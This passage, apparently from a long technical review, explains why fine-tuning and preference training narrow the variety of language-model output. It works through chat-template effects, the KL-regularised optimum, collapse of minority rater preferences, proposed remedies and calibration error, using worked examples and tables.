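The comparison does not isolate the number of teachers, because the two sets of examples also differ in their tasks and in whether they include reasoning, and training started from different models. At SFT, the Think model lost more variety than the Instruct model on 12 of the 15 tasks, about the same on one, and less on two. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, deliberately varied the sources of machine-written training data and found that a wider range of sources helped preserve the breadth of a model's output.

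More teachers may only delay the loss, though. After all three stages, the Think and Instruct models had almost the same diversity, with the Think models slightly ahead on 11 of the 15 tasks. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply variety falls, but perhaps not how much remains at the end. This conclusion rests on two series of models, one of which branched off from the other.

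### Is the reasoning to blame?

A long chain of reasoning might lead every sample to the same answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer directly by inserting an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They report that diversity did not recover, and conclude that the narrowing comes from the model's weights, not the format of its output.

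Their detailed results support this for most tasks but not for summaries:

| Summaries of | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| BBC articles (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

With its reasoning suppressed, the finished model wrote summaries of Reddit posts that were almost as varied as the base model's, but worse than those it wrote with reasoning. An automatic judge preferred 13% of them to a reference summary, down from 38%. For the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the share fell from 98% to 50%. Some of the recovered variety may therefore be new mistakes. On the other 12 tasks, suppressing the reasoning changed the score by less than 0.06.

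### The chat format sets off some of the narrowing

Before an assistant receives a question, software normally wraps it in a chat template, whose markers show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Fine-tuning uses the same markers, so a model can learn to associate them with a particular way of answering.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested this by giving the same models the same instructions with and without the template. They used five small post-trained models and nine tasks, with temperature 1 and nucleus sampling at 0.9. Diversity was higher without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations. These are the semantic diversity scores for continuing short everyday stories from a collection called ROCStories:

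| Model | With chat template | Instruction alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT only | 0.39 | 0.56 |

Removing the template roughly doubled the diversity of three of the models. The template also reduces diversity in the Tülu model, which was trained only to imitate examples, so the effect does not depend on preference training. When Yun and colleagues requested 1,024 random news items from one model, the instruction alone produced items about sport, health, politics and other topics, while adding the template made them overwhelmingly about science.

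Replacing the template's usual markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little. Plain-text labels for the user and the assistant gave more variety than the full template but clearly less than the instruction alone. Anything that looks like a conversation seems to bring back some of the trained behaviour. The template lowered the entropy of the next token most clearly near the start of an answer, where a choice of topic or opening restricts everything that follows.

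Janus had noticed something similar with text-davinci-002. Its random numbers became fairly evenly distributed when the prompt imitated a Python session, but much less so when the same code appeared inside a chat. This may also be why the Conjecture post found no narrowing with its computer-session prompts.

These results qualify the conclusion that variety disappears from the weights. Training changes the weights, but part of the change takes effect only in a familiar format, and the model can still produce more varied text in another. However, dropping the template can hurt performance. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a model with several formats and found that it did best on mathematics and detailed instructions when the prompt format matched the training format, though the match mattered little for general-knowledge questions.

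### How much of the loss is fewer mistakes?

If a base model gives six different answers to a sum and five are wrong, a model that always gives the right one is less varied and more useful. To separate this effect from a real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity twice, once over all 16 answers and once over the correct answers only. The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

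(C_base − C_trained) / (A_base − A_trained)

where A is the diversity of all answers and C that of the correct ones. The rest of the loss comes from removing the variety that wrong answers had added. For the finished Instruct model, the average scores give:

| Task | All answers: base | All answers: Instruct | Correct only: base | Correct only: Instruct | Loss remaining among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
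| IFEval (detailed instructions) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (basic programs) | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

In their own summary, Karouzos and colleagues attribute 83% of the lost variety to real narrowing on IFEval, 57–64% on the three mathematics tasks, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. The average scores imply roughly the same shares except on MBPP, where they imply that most of the loss came from real narrowing rather than fewer errors. The summary may average over models or problems differently.

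The ranking makes sense because IFEval asks for things like a text of a certain length or without a certain word, which many different texts can satisfy. The base model's successful answers were almost as varied as its failures, so removing the failures explains little of the loss. But on HumanEval, the base model's working programs were quite similar, and most of its variety came from programs that didn't work.

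The score for correct answers covers only problems that a model solved at least twice. For the base model, these are probably the easier problems, where correct solutions tend to resemble each other. If so, the method underestimates the base model's variety, and therefore how much the correct answers narrowed.

Embeddings may also miss differences in how programs work. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compared the structure of correct programs by measuring the share of code fragments that two programs do not have in common. On HumanEval, this share fell only from 0.59 for the base model to 0.53 for Think. On MBPP it fell from 0.93 to 0.59, so the correct programs became substantially less varied by this measure too.

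Stable overall diversity can hide a loss of diversity among working programs, as one of the RL-Zero models shows. After extended training on code, about two-thirds of its HumanEval programs worked, compared with less than a fifth for the base model. Diversity across all programs rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44, but diversity among working programs fell from 0.12 to 0.07.

The variety of a model's answers also determines how much it gains from majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers. With 16 samples per problem, voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Much of that difference is because Think was already right so often. A fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning, which both solved about 49% of the algebra problems on the first attempt. Voting added 15 percentage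 points for the RL-Zero model but only 7 for the Think model, whose correct answers were half as varied.

On HumanEval, Think solved 88% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 81% for Instruct. Given 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98% and Think solved 96%. More attempts help little if they repeat the same approach.

### Why preference training can also increase useful variety

A user who asks for ten ideas cares about how many good and different ideas there are. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, call this effective semantic diversity. To measure it without human judges, they wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify the input of a program but not what it should do with that input. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input,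 and two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results on all of them. One version of the score is

effective diversity = number of distinct valid programs / number of programs drawn

They also asked for stories in response to 100 prompts. A language model rated how good each story was and how much pairs of stories overlapped in ideas and themes. A pair scored highly only if both stories were good and different.

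Shypula and colleagues compared base, SFT and preference-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, counting both DPO and reinforcement learning as preference tuning. When they ignored quality, preference-tuned models were much less diverse than SFT models, as in earlier studies. When they took quality into account, preference-tuned models scored higher on diversity than SFT models, by 0.77 standard deviations for programs and 1.54 for stories. SFT models scored higher than base models on both.

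Among valid programs, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models. The preference-tuned models still produced more variety overall because they wrote many more valid programs.

A small calculation shows how both findings can hold. Let v be the share of answers that are good, and d the chance that two good answers differ. The chance that two random answers are both good and different is then v² × d. Suppose an SFT model has v = 0.5 and d = 0.9, and preference training changes these to 0.8 and 0.6. Variety among good answers falls by a third, but the chance of getting two good, different answers rises from 0.23 to 0.38. With v at 0.8, d could fall to about 0.35 before that chance dropped below the SFT model's.

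The result also depends on how many answers the user draws. Suppose half of model A's answers are good and these are spread evenly over 20 kinds, while 90% of model B's answers are good but spread over only 8 kinds. The expected number of different kinds of good answer is:

| Answers drawn | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 32 | 11.1 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 18.4 | 8.0 |

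Model B is better for someone who reads a handful of suggestions, while Model A is better for someone who can generate a hundred and easily discard the bad ones, for instance by running a program's tests. Shypula and colleagues drew 32 answers, so their ranking of the models might change with many more samples.

As printed, the pairwise version of their program score counts a valid program and an invalid one as different, so a model would still score about 0.5 if half its programs were invalid and the rest were identical. The count of distinct valid programs does not have this problem, and neither does the score for stories, which relies on a language model's judgement.

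The evidence about RLHF specifically is also more limited than the main result suggests. Shypula and colleagues avoided comparing Ai2's Tülu models with Meta's preference-tuned models because their training differs in too many ways. The direct comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning therefore relies on Tülu 3, whose reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards. DPO's advantage over SFT was clear for stories but not statistically significant for programs.

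### When there is no wrong answer

Counting errors is of little use for stories, opinions and reviews, where many answers are acceptable. Using an automatic judge, Karouzos and colleagues found that the finished Think and Instruct models' stories beat the base model's in 97% of comparisons. But the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Vocabulary and phrasing still became more varied, with Think's distinct n-gram score rising from 0.23 to 0.80. Shypula and colleagues also found that preference tuning made the wording of stories more varied.

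These stories have much the same content in different words, whereas Kirk and colleagues' summaries became more alike in both wording and meaning. Part of the rise in the score may reflect repetition in the base model's text, a problem the Conjecture researchers had also seen in davinci. Raising the base model's temperature to the recommended value of 1 increased that model's score to 0.36.

Less variety can improve a model's output on some tasks and worsen it on others. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compared the variety in models' output with the variety in human-written data. For code, the narrowing favoured efficient solutions. For books that had divided readers, the models tended to write only positive reviews. A negative review of such a book is not an error, so greater accuracy cannot explain the loss of negative reviews.

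The steepest losses in Olmo's Think models were on questions of this kind. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, the finished Think model kept only 22% of the base model's semantic diversity, yet its answers contradicted each other nearly as much. On a scale where 1 means that contradictions and agreements balance, Think scored 1.04, the base model 1.09 and the Instruct model 0.95. Think's contradictions could mean that it still expresses opposing views in similar language, or just that it is inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which, because they measured how far answers differ but not whose views are missing.

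## Why does optimising a reward concentrate the output?

Olmo's Think models lost most of their variety by imitating examples, before their training used any rewards. Reinforcement learning narrows the output in a different way, through the objective it maximises, and would do so even if the SFT model were as varied as the base model.

### Maximising reward alone

Suppose that, for the earlier prompt "My favourite season is", a reward model gives "autumn" a reward of 1, "spring" 0.8, "summer" 0.5 and "winter" 0. These gaps represent mild preferences. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 55% of raters would prefer "autumn" to "spring", and 27% would even prefer "winter" to "autumn".

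A policy that keeps the base model's probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 receives an average reward of 0.815. Moving probability from any other season to "autumn" raises the average, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the policy always answers "autumn". For any prompt with a single best-scored answer, always giving that answer maximises the average reward, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

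Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). Better exploration would not prevent it, and neither would a perfect reward model, which would still rank one answer first. A full distribution is useful because it shows how uncertain the model is and lets a program compare several samples before choosing, though Korbak et al. concede that someone who wants a translation may care only about the best one.

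When several answers tie for the highest reward, every mixture of them has the same average reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that such ties are normal in RLVR, where every correct answer gets 1 and every wrong answer gets 0. A policy that always repeats one correct solution therefore scores as well as a policy that uses all of them.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

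With a KL penalty, dropping the reference model's other answers has a cost. For a single prompt, the policy maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the sums run over all possible answers y. To find the maximum, multiply each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

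Solving this definition for the reward gives r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z. Substituting it into J(π) cancels the reference model and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π*(y) )

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Since Z does not depend on the policy, π* is the only policy that maximises the objective.

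For the four seasons, the formula gives:

| Policy | autumn | spring | summer | winter | Entropy (bits) | Two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 1.65 | 37% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 58% | 29% | 11% | 2% | 1.43 | 44% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 92% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.0004% | 0.40 | 86% |
| Optimum at β = 0.02 | 99.997% | 0.003% | almost 0 | almost 0 | below 0.001 | over 99.9% |

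With the KL penalty coefficient OpenAI used for InstructGPT, 0.02, the best possible policy almost always names autumn, even though 45% of raters prefer "spring" to "autumn".

The probabilities change so sharply because the reward sits in an exponent. For two answers a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = ( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example with a KL penalty weight of β = 0.001, which it describes as a common value. If the reference model assigns two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward answer e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as probable as the other.

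The objective also falls only slightly if training removes the variety that the optimal policy contains. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the seasons scores 0.939 after the penalty, and a policy that always answers "autumn" scores 0.931. A small error in the reward model or the optimisation could easily outweigh that difference.

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that the formula applies only when the objective includes the KL penalty. It therefore doesn't describe RLVR without this penalty, such as the training of Ai2's RL-Zero models.

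### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the strength of the evidence for it, then rescales the results to sum to one. Here the reference model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior.

This reading explains why the KL penalty belongs in the objective, since without it the prior would have no influence. It also separates two decisions that reinforcement learning combines: which distribution the developers want, and how to get a model close to it. Reinforcement learning is only one way to get a model close to that distribution. If the evidence only rules out some answers, a program can sample from the reference model and discard those answers, and the remaining samples follow the posterior exactly.

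Korbak and colleagues conclude that the penalty lets a model keep the fluency and diversity it started with, but how much diversity the posterior keeps depends on β. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% prefer another. At β = 1, the evidence multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred answer by 1.5, which matches the raters' split. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.5¹⁰, as if ten independent pieces of evidence had each favoured that answer. At β = 0.02, the effect is the same as that of fifty pieces. In Bayesian terms, RLHF with a small β counts the same evidence many times and produces an overconfident posterior.

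### From a small majority to near-unanimity

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the outcome preference collapse: the trained model practically ignores what a minority of raters prefer. They assume a reward model that represents the raters perfectly, so the collapse does not depend on poor data. For two answers, the formula becomes

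odds after training = odds in the reference model × (odds among raters)^(1/β)

If the reference model finds A and B equally probable, the optimal policy chooses A this often:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 99.996% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |

The 98% matches the earlier DPO example because DPO has the same optimum. The policy reproduces the raters' split only if β = 1 and the reference model gives A and B equal probability. If the reference model instead gives B nine times the probability of A, a policy trained at β = 1 chooses A 14% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family does not remove this dependence on the reference model.

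Researchers tested how neutral real reference models are by sampling two answers to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B models and comparing their probabilities. One answer usually had nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible, since longer answers tend to be far less probable.

This comparison is between individual strings, so it probably overstates the effect on opinions. A model can express an opinion in countless wordings, each with a tiny probability. If all wordings of an opinion earn the same reward, the formula multiplies the opinion's total probability by the same factor as each wording's. Two opinions can therefore be equally probable even when any two sampled strings are not.

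Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus of −ln π(y | x), which rewards the policy for spreading probability across answers. The optimum then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, which preserves a 51-to-49 split among raters. But without a reference model to keep the text sensible, the trained model sometimes wrote nonsense, such as the word "thank" over and over. So they applied the bonus only to answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

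This version represented raters' disagreement more faithfully, bringing the models' choices between pairs of answers 29–41% closer to the reward model's preferences. But it did not make the text more varied. At β = 1, the Llama model's output was more predictable with the best setting of the new method than with standard RLHF (average entropy 0.79 versus 1.05), and its answers were more than twice as long.

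### One reward for people who disagree

These calculations give the same result whether 60% of raters always prefer A or every rater prefers A 60% of the time. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studies disagreement between groups and shows that a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how many comparisons each group supplied.

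If 80% of raters always want a short answer and the rest a long one, the reward for short answers is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. This gap still reflects the size of the minority: at β = 1, with a reference model that writes short and long answers equally often, the optimal policy would write a long answer 20% of the time. At β = 0.1, it would write one about once in a million answers.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far a policy trained on one reward falls short of the best policy for a particular group. The bound increases with how distinctive the group's preferences are and with 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the feedback. Distinctive preferences can raise the bound more than small group size can, because 1 − η only rises from 0.5 to 0.91 as a group shrinks from half of the raters to one in eleven.

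Their experiments show a steeper effect. GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different preferences, and the researchers trained a single reward model on mixtures of both groups' choices. With equal numbers of raters, the reward model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group was twice as large, this fell to 49%, no better than guessing, and at ten to one it was 42%. Accuracy for the first group stayed at about 72% in all the unequal mixtures.

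In another test, with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured positive text and 20% favoured short text. After RLHF, the model wrote very positive reviews and ignored brevity. A review can be both positive and short, so the minority lost out because of how the training combined the preferences. When Chakraborty and colleagues gave each group its own reward model and trained the policy to improve the result for whichever group was worse off, it wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

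### When answers are equally good

In the formula, giving all good answers the same reward prevents further narrowing among them. When r(a) = r(b), the exponential equals 1, so the two answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If "autumn" and "winter" both earned the highest reward, "autumn" would still be ten times as probable as "winter".

GX-Chen and colleagues also count this as mode collapse, because they call a distribution diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. An answer that is equally good but rare in the reference model stays rare, and lowering β never helps it. Unequal rewards remove variety that the reference model had, whereas here training fails to add variety that it lacked.

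When rewards differ, β determines whether the optimal policy favours answers that are more probable in the reference model or answers with higher rewards. In one simulation, an answer with a reward of 0.75 was more probable in the reference model than an answer with a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the optimum switches from one to the other at β = 0.13. The trained policies made this switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

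GX-Chen and colleagues also examined the direction of the penalty. The usual form is called reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's, so it charges heavily for dropping any of them, and many researchers expect it to preserve variety. With a forward penalty, the optimum is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the four seasons at β = 0.1, it gives:

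| Penalty | autumn | spring | summer | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (usual) | 92% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.0004% |
| Forward KL | 85% | 12% | 2.7% | 0.5% |

At β = 0.1, forward KL makes "winter" more than a thousand times as probable as reverse KL does, but "autumn" still dominates. Lowering β to 0.02 under forward KL raises the share of "autumn" to 96%. As with reverse KL, answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the two penalties have the same optimum if the rewards are suitably changed. In the seasons example, switching to forward KL at β = 0.1 has the same effect as keeping reverse KL and shrinking the reward gap between "autumn" and "winter" from 1 to 0.29.

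Since the rewards and the reference model determine the optimum, GX-Chen and colleagues changed the rewards. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good answer. It then picks the good answer z that the reference model finds most probable, and gives every good answer y the reward

r(z) + β ln( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

The added term cancels the reference model's preference for z. With a threshold of 0.5 and β = 0.1, "autumn" keeps its reward of 1, "spring" gets 1.05, "summer" gets 1.12 and "winter" still gets 0. The optimal policy then names each of the three good seasons a third of the time, which does not match how often people choose them.

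MARA was tested by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Under ordinary training with a KL penalty, the model ended up producing only one of the two numbers in all but one of the runs, for every value tried of the penalty's weight, β. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

MARA's gains were modest in a test on creative requests with a smaller Qwen model. The model gave an average of 4.0 substantially different answers before training, 3.9 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 4.6 with the better version of MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. Semantic diversity, measured with embeddings, did not improve over ordinary training, but the reward from a second reward model not used in training rose from 1.28 to 1.60.

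The theory does not fully explain the experiment with 1 and 2. Under the formula, the two numbers should keep their reference ratio, so the policy should go on producing both unless the base model almost never chose one of them. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model favoured, but others settled on 2, contrary to the prediction, so something other than the optimum must have decided the result.

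### Why training can collapse anyway

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the cause in the updates. A policy learns from its own samples, so an answer that it gives often receives more updates than an equally good answer that it gives rarely. For a simplified policy with one adjustable score per answer, they derive how the ratio between two probabilities changes over time:

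d/dt ln( p_i / p_j ) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

An answer's advantage, a, is its reward minus the current average reward. If two answers have the same positive advantage, the probability of the more likely one grows faster, so the gap between them widens.

For example, suppose a policy gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and wrong answers the other 50%. If we follow the equation until only 1% of the answers are wrong, the two correct ones end up at about 82% and 17%. The ratio between them grows from 1.5 to nearly 5, although both earned the same reward throughout.

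Sinha and colleagues' equation allows exceptions to the collapse they describe as inevitable. If every answer the policy gives earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. In the example, the drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantages of the correct answers shrink towards zero.

A KL penalty opposes the collapse during training, which they argue is all it does, but including it in the objective also changes where training should end. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum then gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could give, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This guarantee is weak in practice because the probability can be tiny. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy names "winter" only about four times in a million.

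As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides an answer's reward by its frequency among the samples for the same prompt. Frequent answers then lose their advantage, and the policy settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward. For the four seasons, the probabilities become 43%, 35%, 22% and 0%, with an entropy of 1.53 bits.

They added the scaling to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that scores several answers to a prompt and compares each with the group's average. On puzzles with many valid solutions, they measured how many of the solutions the trained models found:

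| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some data | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit observations | 10% | 61% |

These gains are large, but the method suits puzzles better than conversation because it requires identifying when two samples give the same answer, which is hard for essays or advice. Sinha and colleagues also say that it does not directly apply to PPO with a learned value function, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

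Rewards learned from human comparisons pose another difficulty, because the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the differences between rewards. Adding 1 to every season's reward would not affect the raters' predicted choices or the ordinary optimum, but it would change the result of inverse probability scaling to 32%, 29%, 24% and 16%.

Dymetman gives a different explanation, which applies even with a KL penalty. When rewards are 1 or 0 and β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model with all wrong answers removed and the proportions among the correct ones unchanged. This policy would make no errors and lose no correct answers, but a language model may be unable to represent it. A model can produce one correct answer reliably just by giving each of its tokens a high probability in turn, but to reproduce the right proportions among all correct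 answers, it must coordinate the probabilities at every point where the answers diverge.

A tiny example shows what happens then. The model writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if the first symbol equals the last. Nine of the 27 sequences qualify, and the reference model writes one of them about 35% of the time. Dymetman restricted the policy so that its third symbol could depend only on the second, which makes the filtered model impossible to copy. He then computed the training exactly, without sampling:

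| Policy | Effective number of sequences | Most probable sequence |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 12.4 | 0-0-0, 37% |
| β = 0.2 | 3.0 | 0-0-0, 63% |
| β = 0.1 | 1.2 | 0-0-0, 97% |
| β = 0.01 | 1.0 | 0-0-0, 99.6% |

The filtered model would have about 7.4 effective sequences. At low β, nearly all of the gain in score comes from making fewer errors, and this restricted policy makes the fewest errors when it repeats itself. Even a policy flexible enough to copy the filtered model collapsed at low β when trained step by step from the reference model.

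*Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety to reverse KL divergence, because minimising it tends to make a model settle on one peak of the target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens only when the model is too inflexible to fit the whole target. Their reply is correct for an ideal model, but Dymetman's example shows how much the outcome depends on the model's flexibility.

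Forward KL has a drawback when the model is inflexible. Dymetman also fitted the restricted policy to the filtered model by minimising forward KL. The result stayed much closer to the filtered model but was correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference model. Dymetman describes his argument as a qualitative prediction, and nobody knows how closely a large language model resembles this restricted policy.

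### A preference for the familiar

The explanation so far applies whichever answers the reward favours. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that rewards may systematically favour answers that were already common, because raters tend to prefer familiar, typical text to unusual text. This tendency is called typicality bias. The guide concludes that mode collapse comes from the preference data as well as the algorithm, and uses this to motivate verbalized sampling, a prompting method that a later section examines.

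The effect is easy to calculate if an answer's probability in the reference model stands for its familiarity. Let raters reward the quality u(y) of an answer plus a bonus for familiarity:

r(y) = u(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(u(y)/β)

The exponent is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, so among answers of equal quality, training has the same effect as lowering the reference model's temperature to 1/(1 + α/β).

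Even a slight bias toward familiar answers is enough to concentrate the output, and unlike the season rewards, it does so without any difference in quality. With α = 0.1, an answer that is ten times as familiar as another of equal quality wins 56% of comparisons. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 2, and a policy trained on four equally good seasons would answer "autumn" 68% of the time, just as the base model does at temperature 0.5. At β = 0.02 the exponent is 6 and the share of "autumn" is 95%.

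Two results described earlier fit this account. In West and Potts's poetry contests, people's overall preferences followed pleasantness rather than originality. Bai and colleagues found that the gender biases of their RLHF models resembled those of ordinary language models at a lower temperature. But neither result measures α, and a poem that readers judge original does not necessarily have a low probability under a reference model.

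A bias towards probable strings does not explain every result. Longer answers are less probable as whole strings, so this bias should make answers shorter, yet raters often reward length and RLHF usually increases it. Raters may instead favour familiar phrasing or ideas. If training only lowered the temperature, it would also preserve the ranking of answers, and raising the temperature again would reverse the change. Janus found that neither was true of text-davinci-002. OpenAI had not used RLHF for that model but had selected training samples by human ratings, so such ratings can do more than make already probable answers more probable.

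### Do trained models behave as the formula predicts?

The formula describes the policy that perfect optimisation would reach, and real training may stop far from it. If the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the optimal policy's average reward is s²/β higher than the reference model's, and its KL divergence from the reference model is s²/(2β²). With s = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy's answers would have to score, on average, ten standard deviations above the reference model's average. The reference model would practically never produce an answer that good, and one may not exist. At β = 0.02, the gap would be fifty standard deviations.

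A policy can only approach such a target gradually, through the answers it samples during training. The answers it happens to find and reinforce early may therefore influence the outcome more than the exact shape of a distant optimum.

The same assumption implies that the gain in reward equals s√(2 × KL), so reward should rise linearly with the square root of the divergence. Bai and colleagues saw roughly this pattern during RLHF, and Korbak and colleagues listed it as something they could not yet explain with their Bayesian account. The match is suggestive at best, because the calculation compares finished optimal policies at different values of β, while Bai and colleagues followed policies during training.

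A more direct test is to change β and measure the variety of the output. In the season example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases the entropy of the optimal policy from 0.40 to 1.43 bits. Xiao and colleagues report the average entropy of the text from models that they trained with standard RLHF:

| Model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| OPT 1.3B | 1.85 | 1.79 | 1.84 |

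Entropy rose slightly with β for the Llama model, as the theory predicts, and showed no trend for the OPT model. All of these models stayed close to their reference models, with a measured KL divergence of at most 0.05, so training probably ended long before the penalty could make much difference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit KL penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping training early.

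The models in the experiment with 1 and 2 departed from the formula in the opposite direction, becoming less varied than it predicts. In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation models, a larger β made summaries of the same post more alike, although the theory predicts more variety, so developers cannot count on a larger β to restore it. The theory explains why RLHF favours narrow policies and which answers are at risk of being lost, but it cannot yet predict how narrow a particular model will become.

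## Do the model's probabilities still work as predictions?

A policy that names autumn as its favourite season 92% of the time is repetitive but not wrong, because the question has no correct answer. On a factual question, the same concentration makes the model's probability a worse prediction of whether its answer is right. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 60% to each of its answers on a set of questions and gets 60% of them right. If reinforcement learning raises that probability to 89% without teaching the model anything about the subject, it will still get 60% right, and anyone who relies on the 89% will trust its answers too much.

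### Measuring calibration error

To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

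A reliability diagram plots these groups with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, the 55% group lies on the diagonal and the other two lie below it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

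ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. In the example, this gives 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.12.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong, for example if it gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy. Many studies therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

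ECE also falls when a model gets more answers right. A model that always gives its answer a probability of 100% has an ECE equal to its error rate, so raising its accuracy from 70% to 90% cuts its ECE from 0.30 to 0.10, even though it still gives every answer 100%.

### Where the confidence comes from

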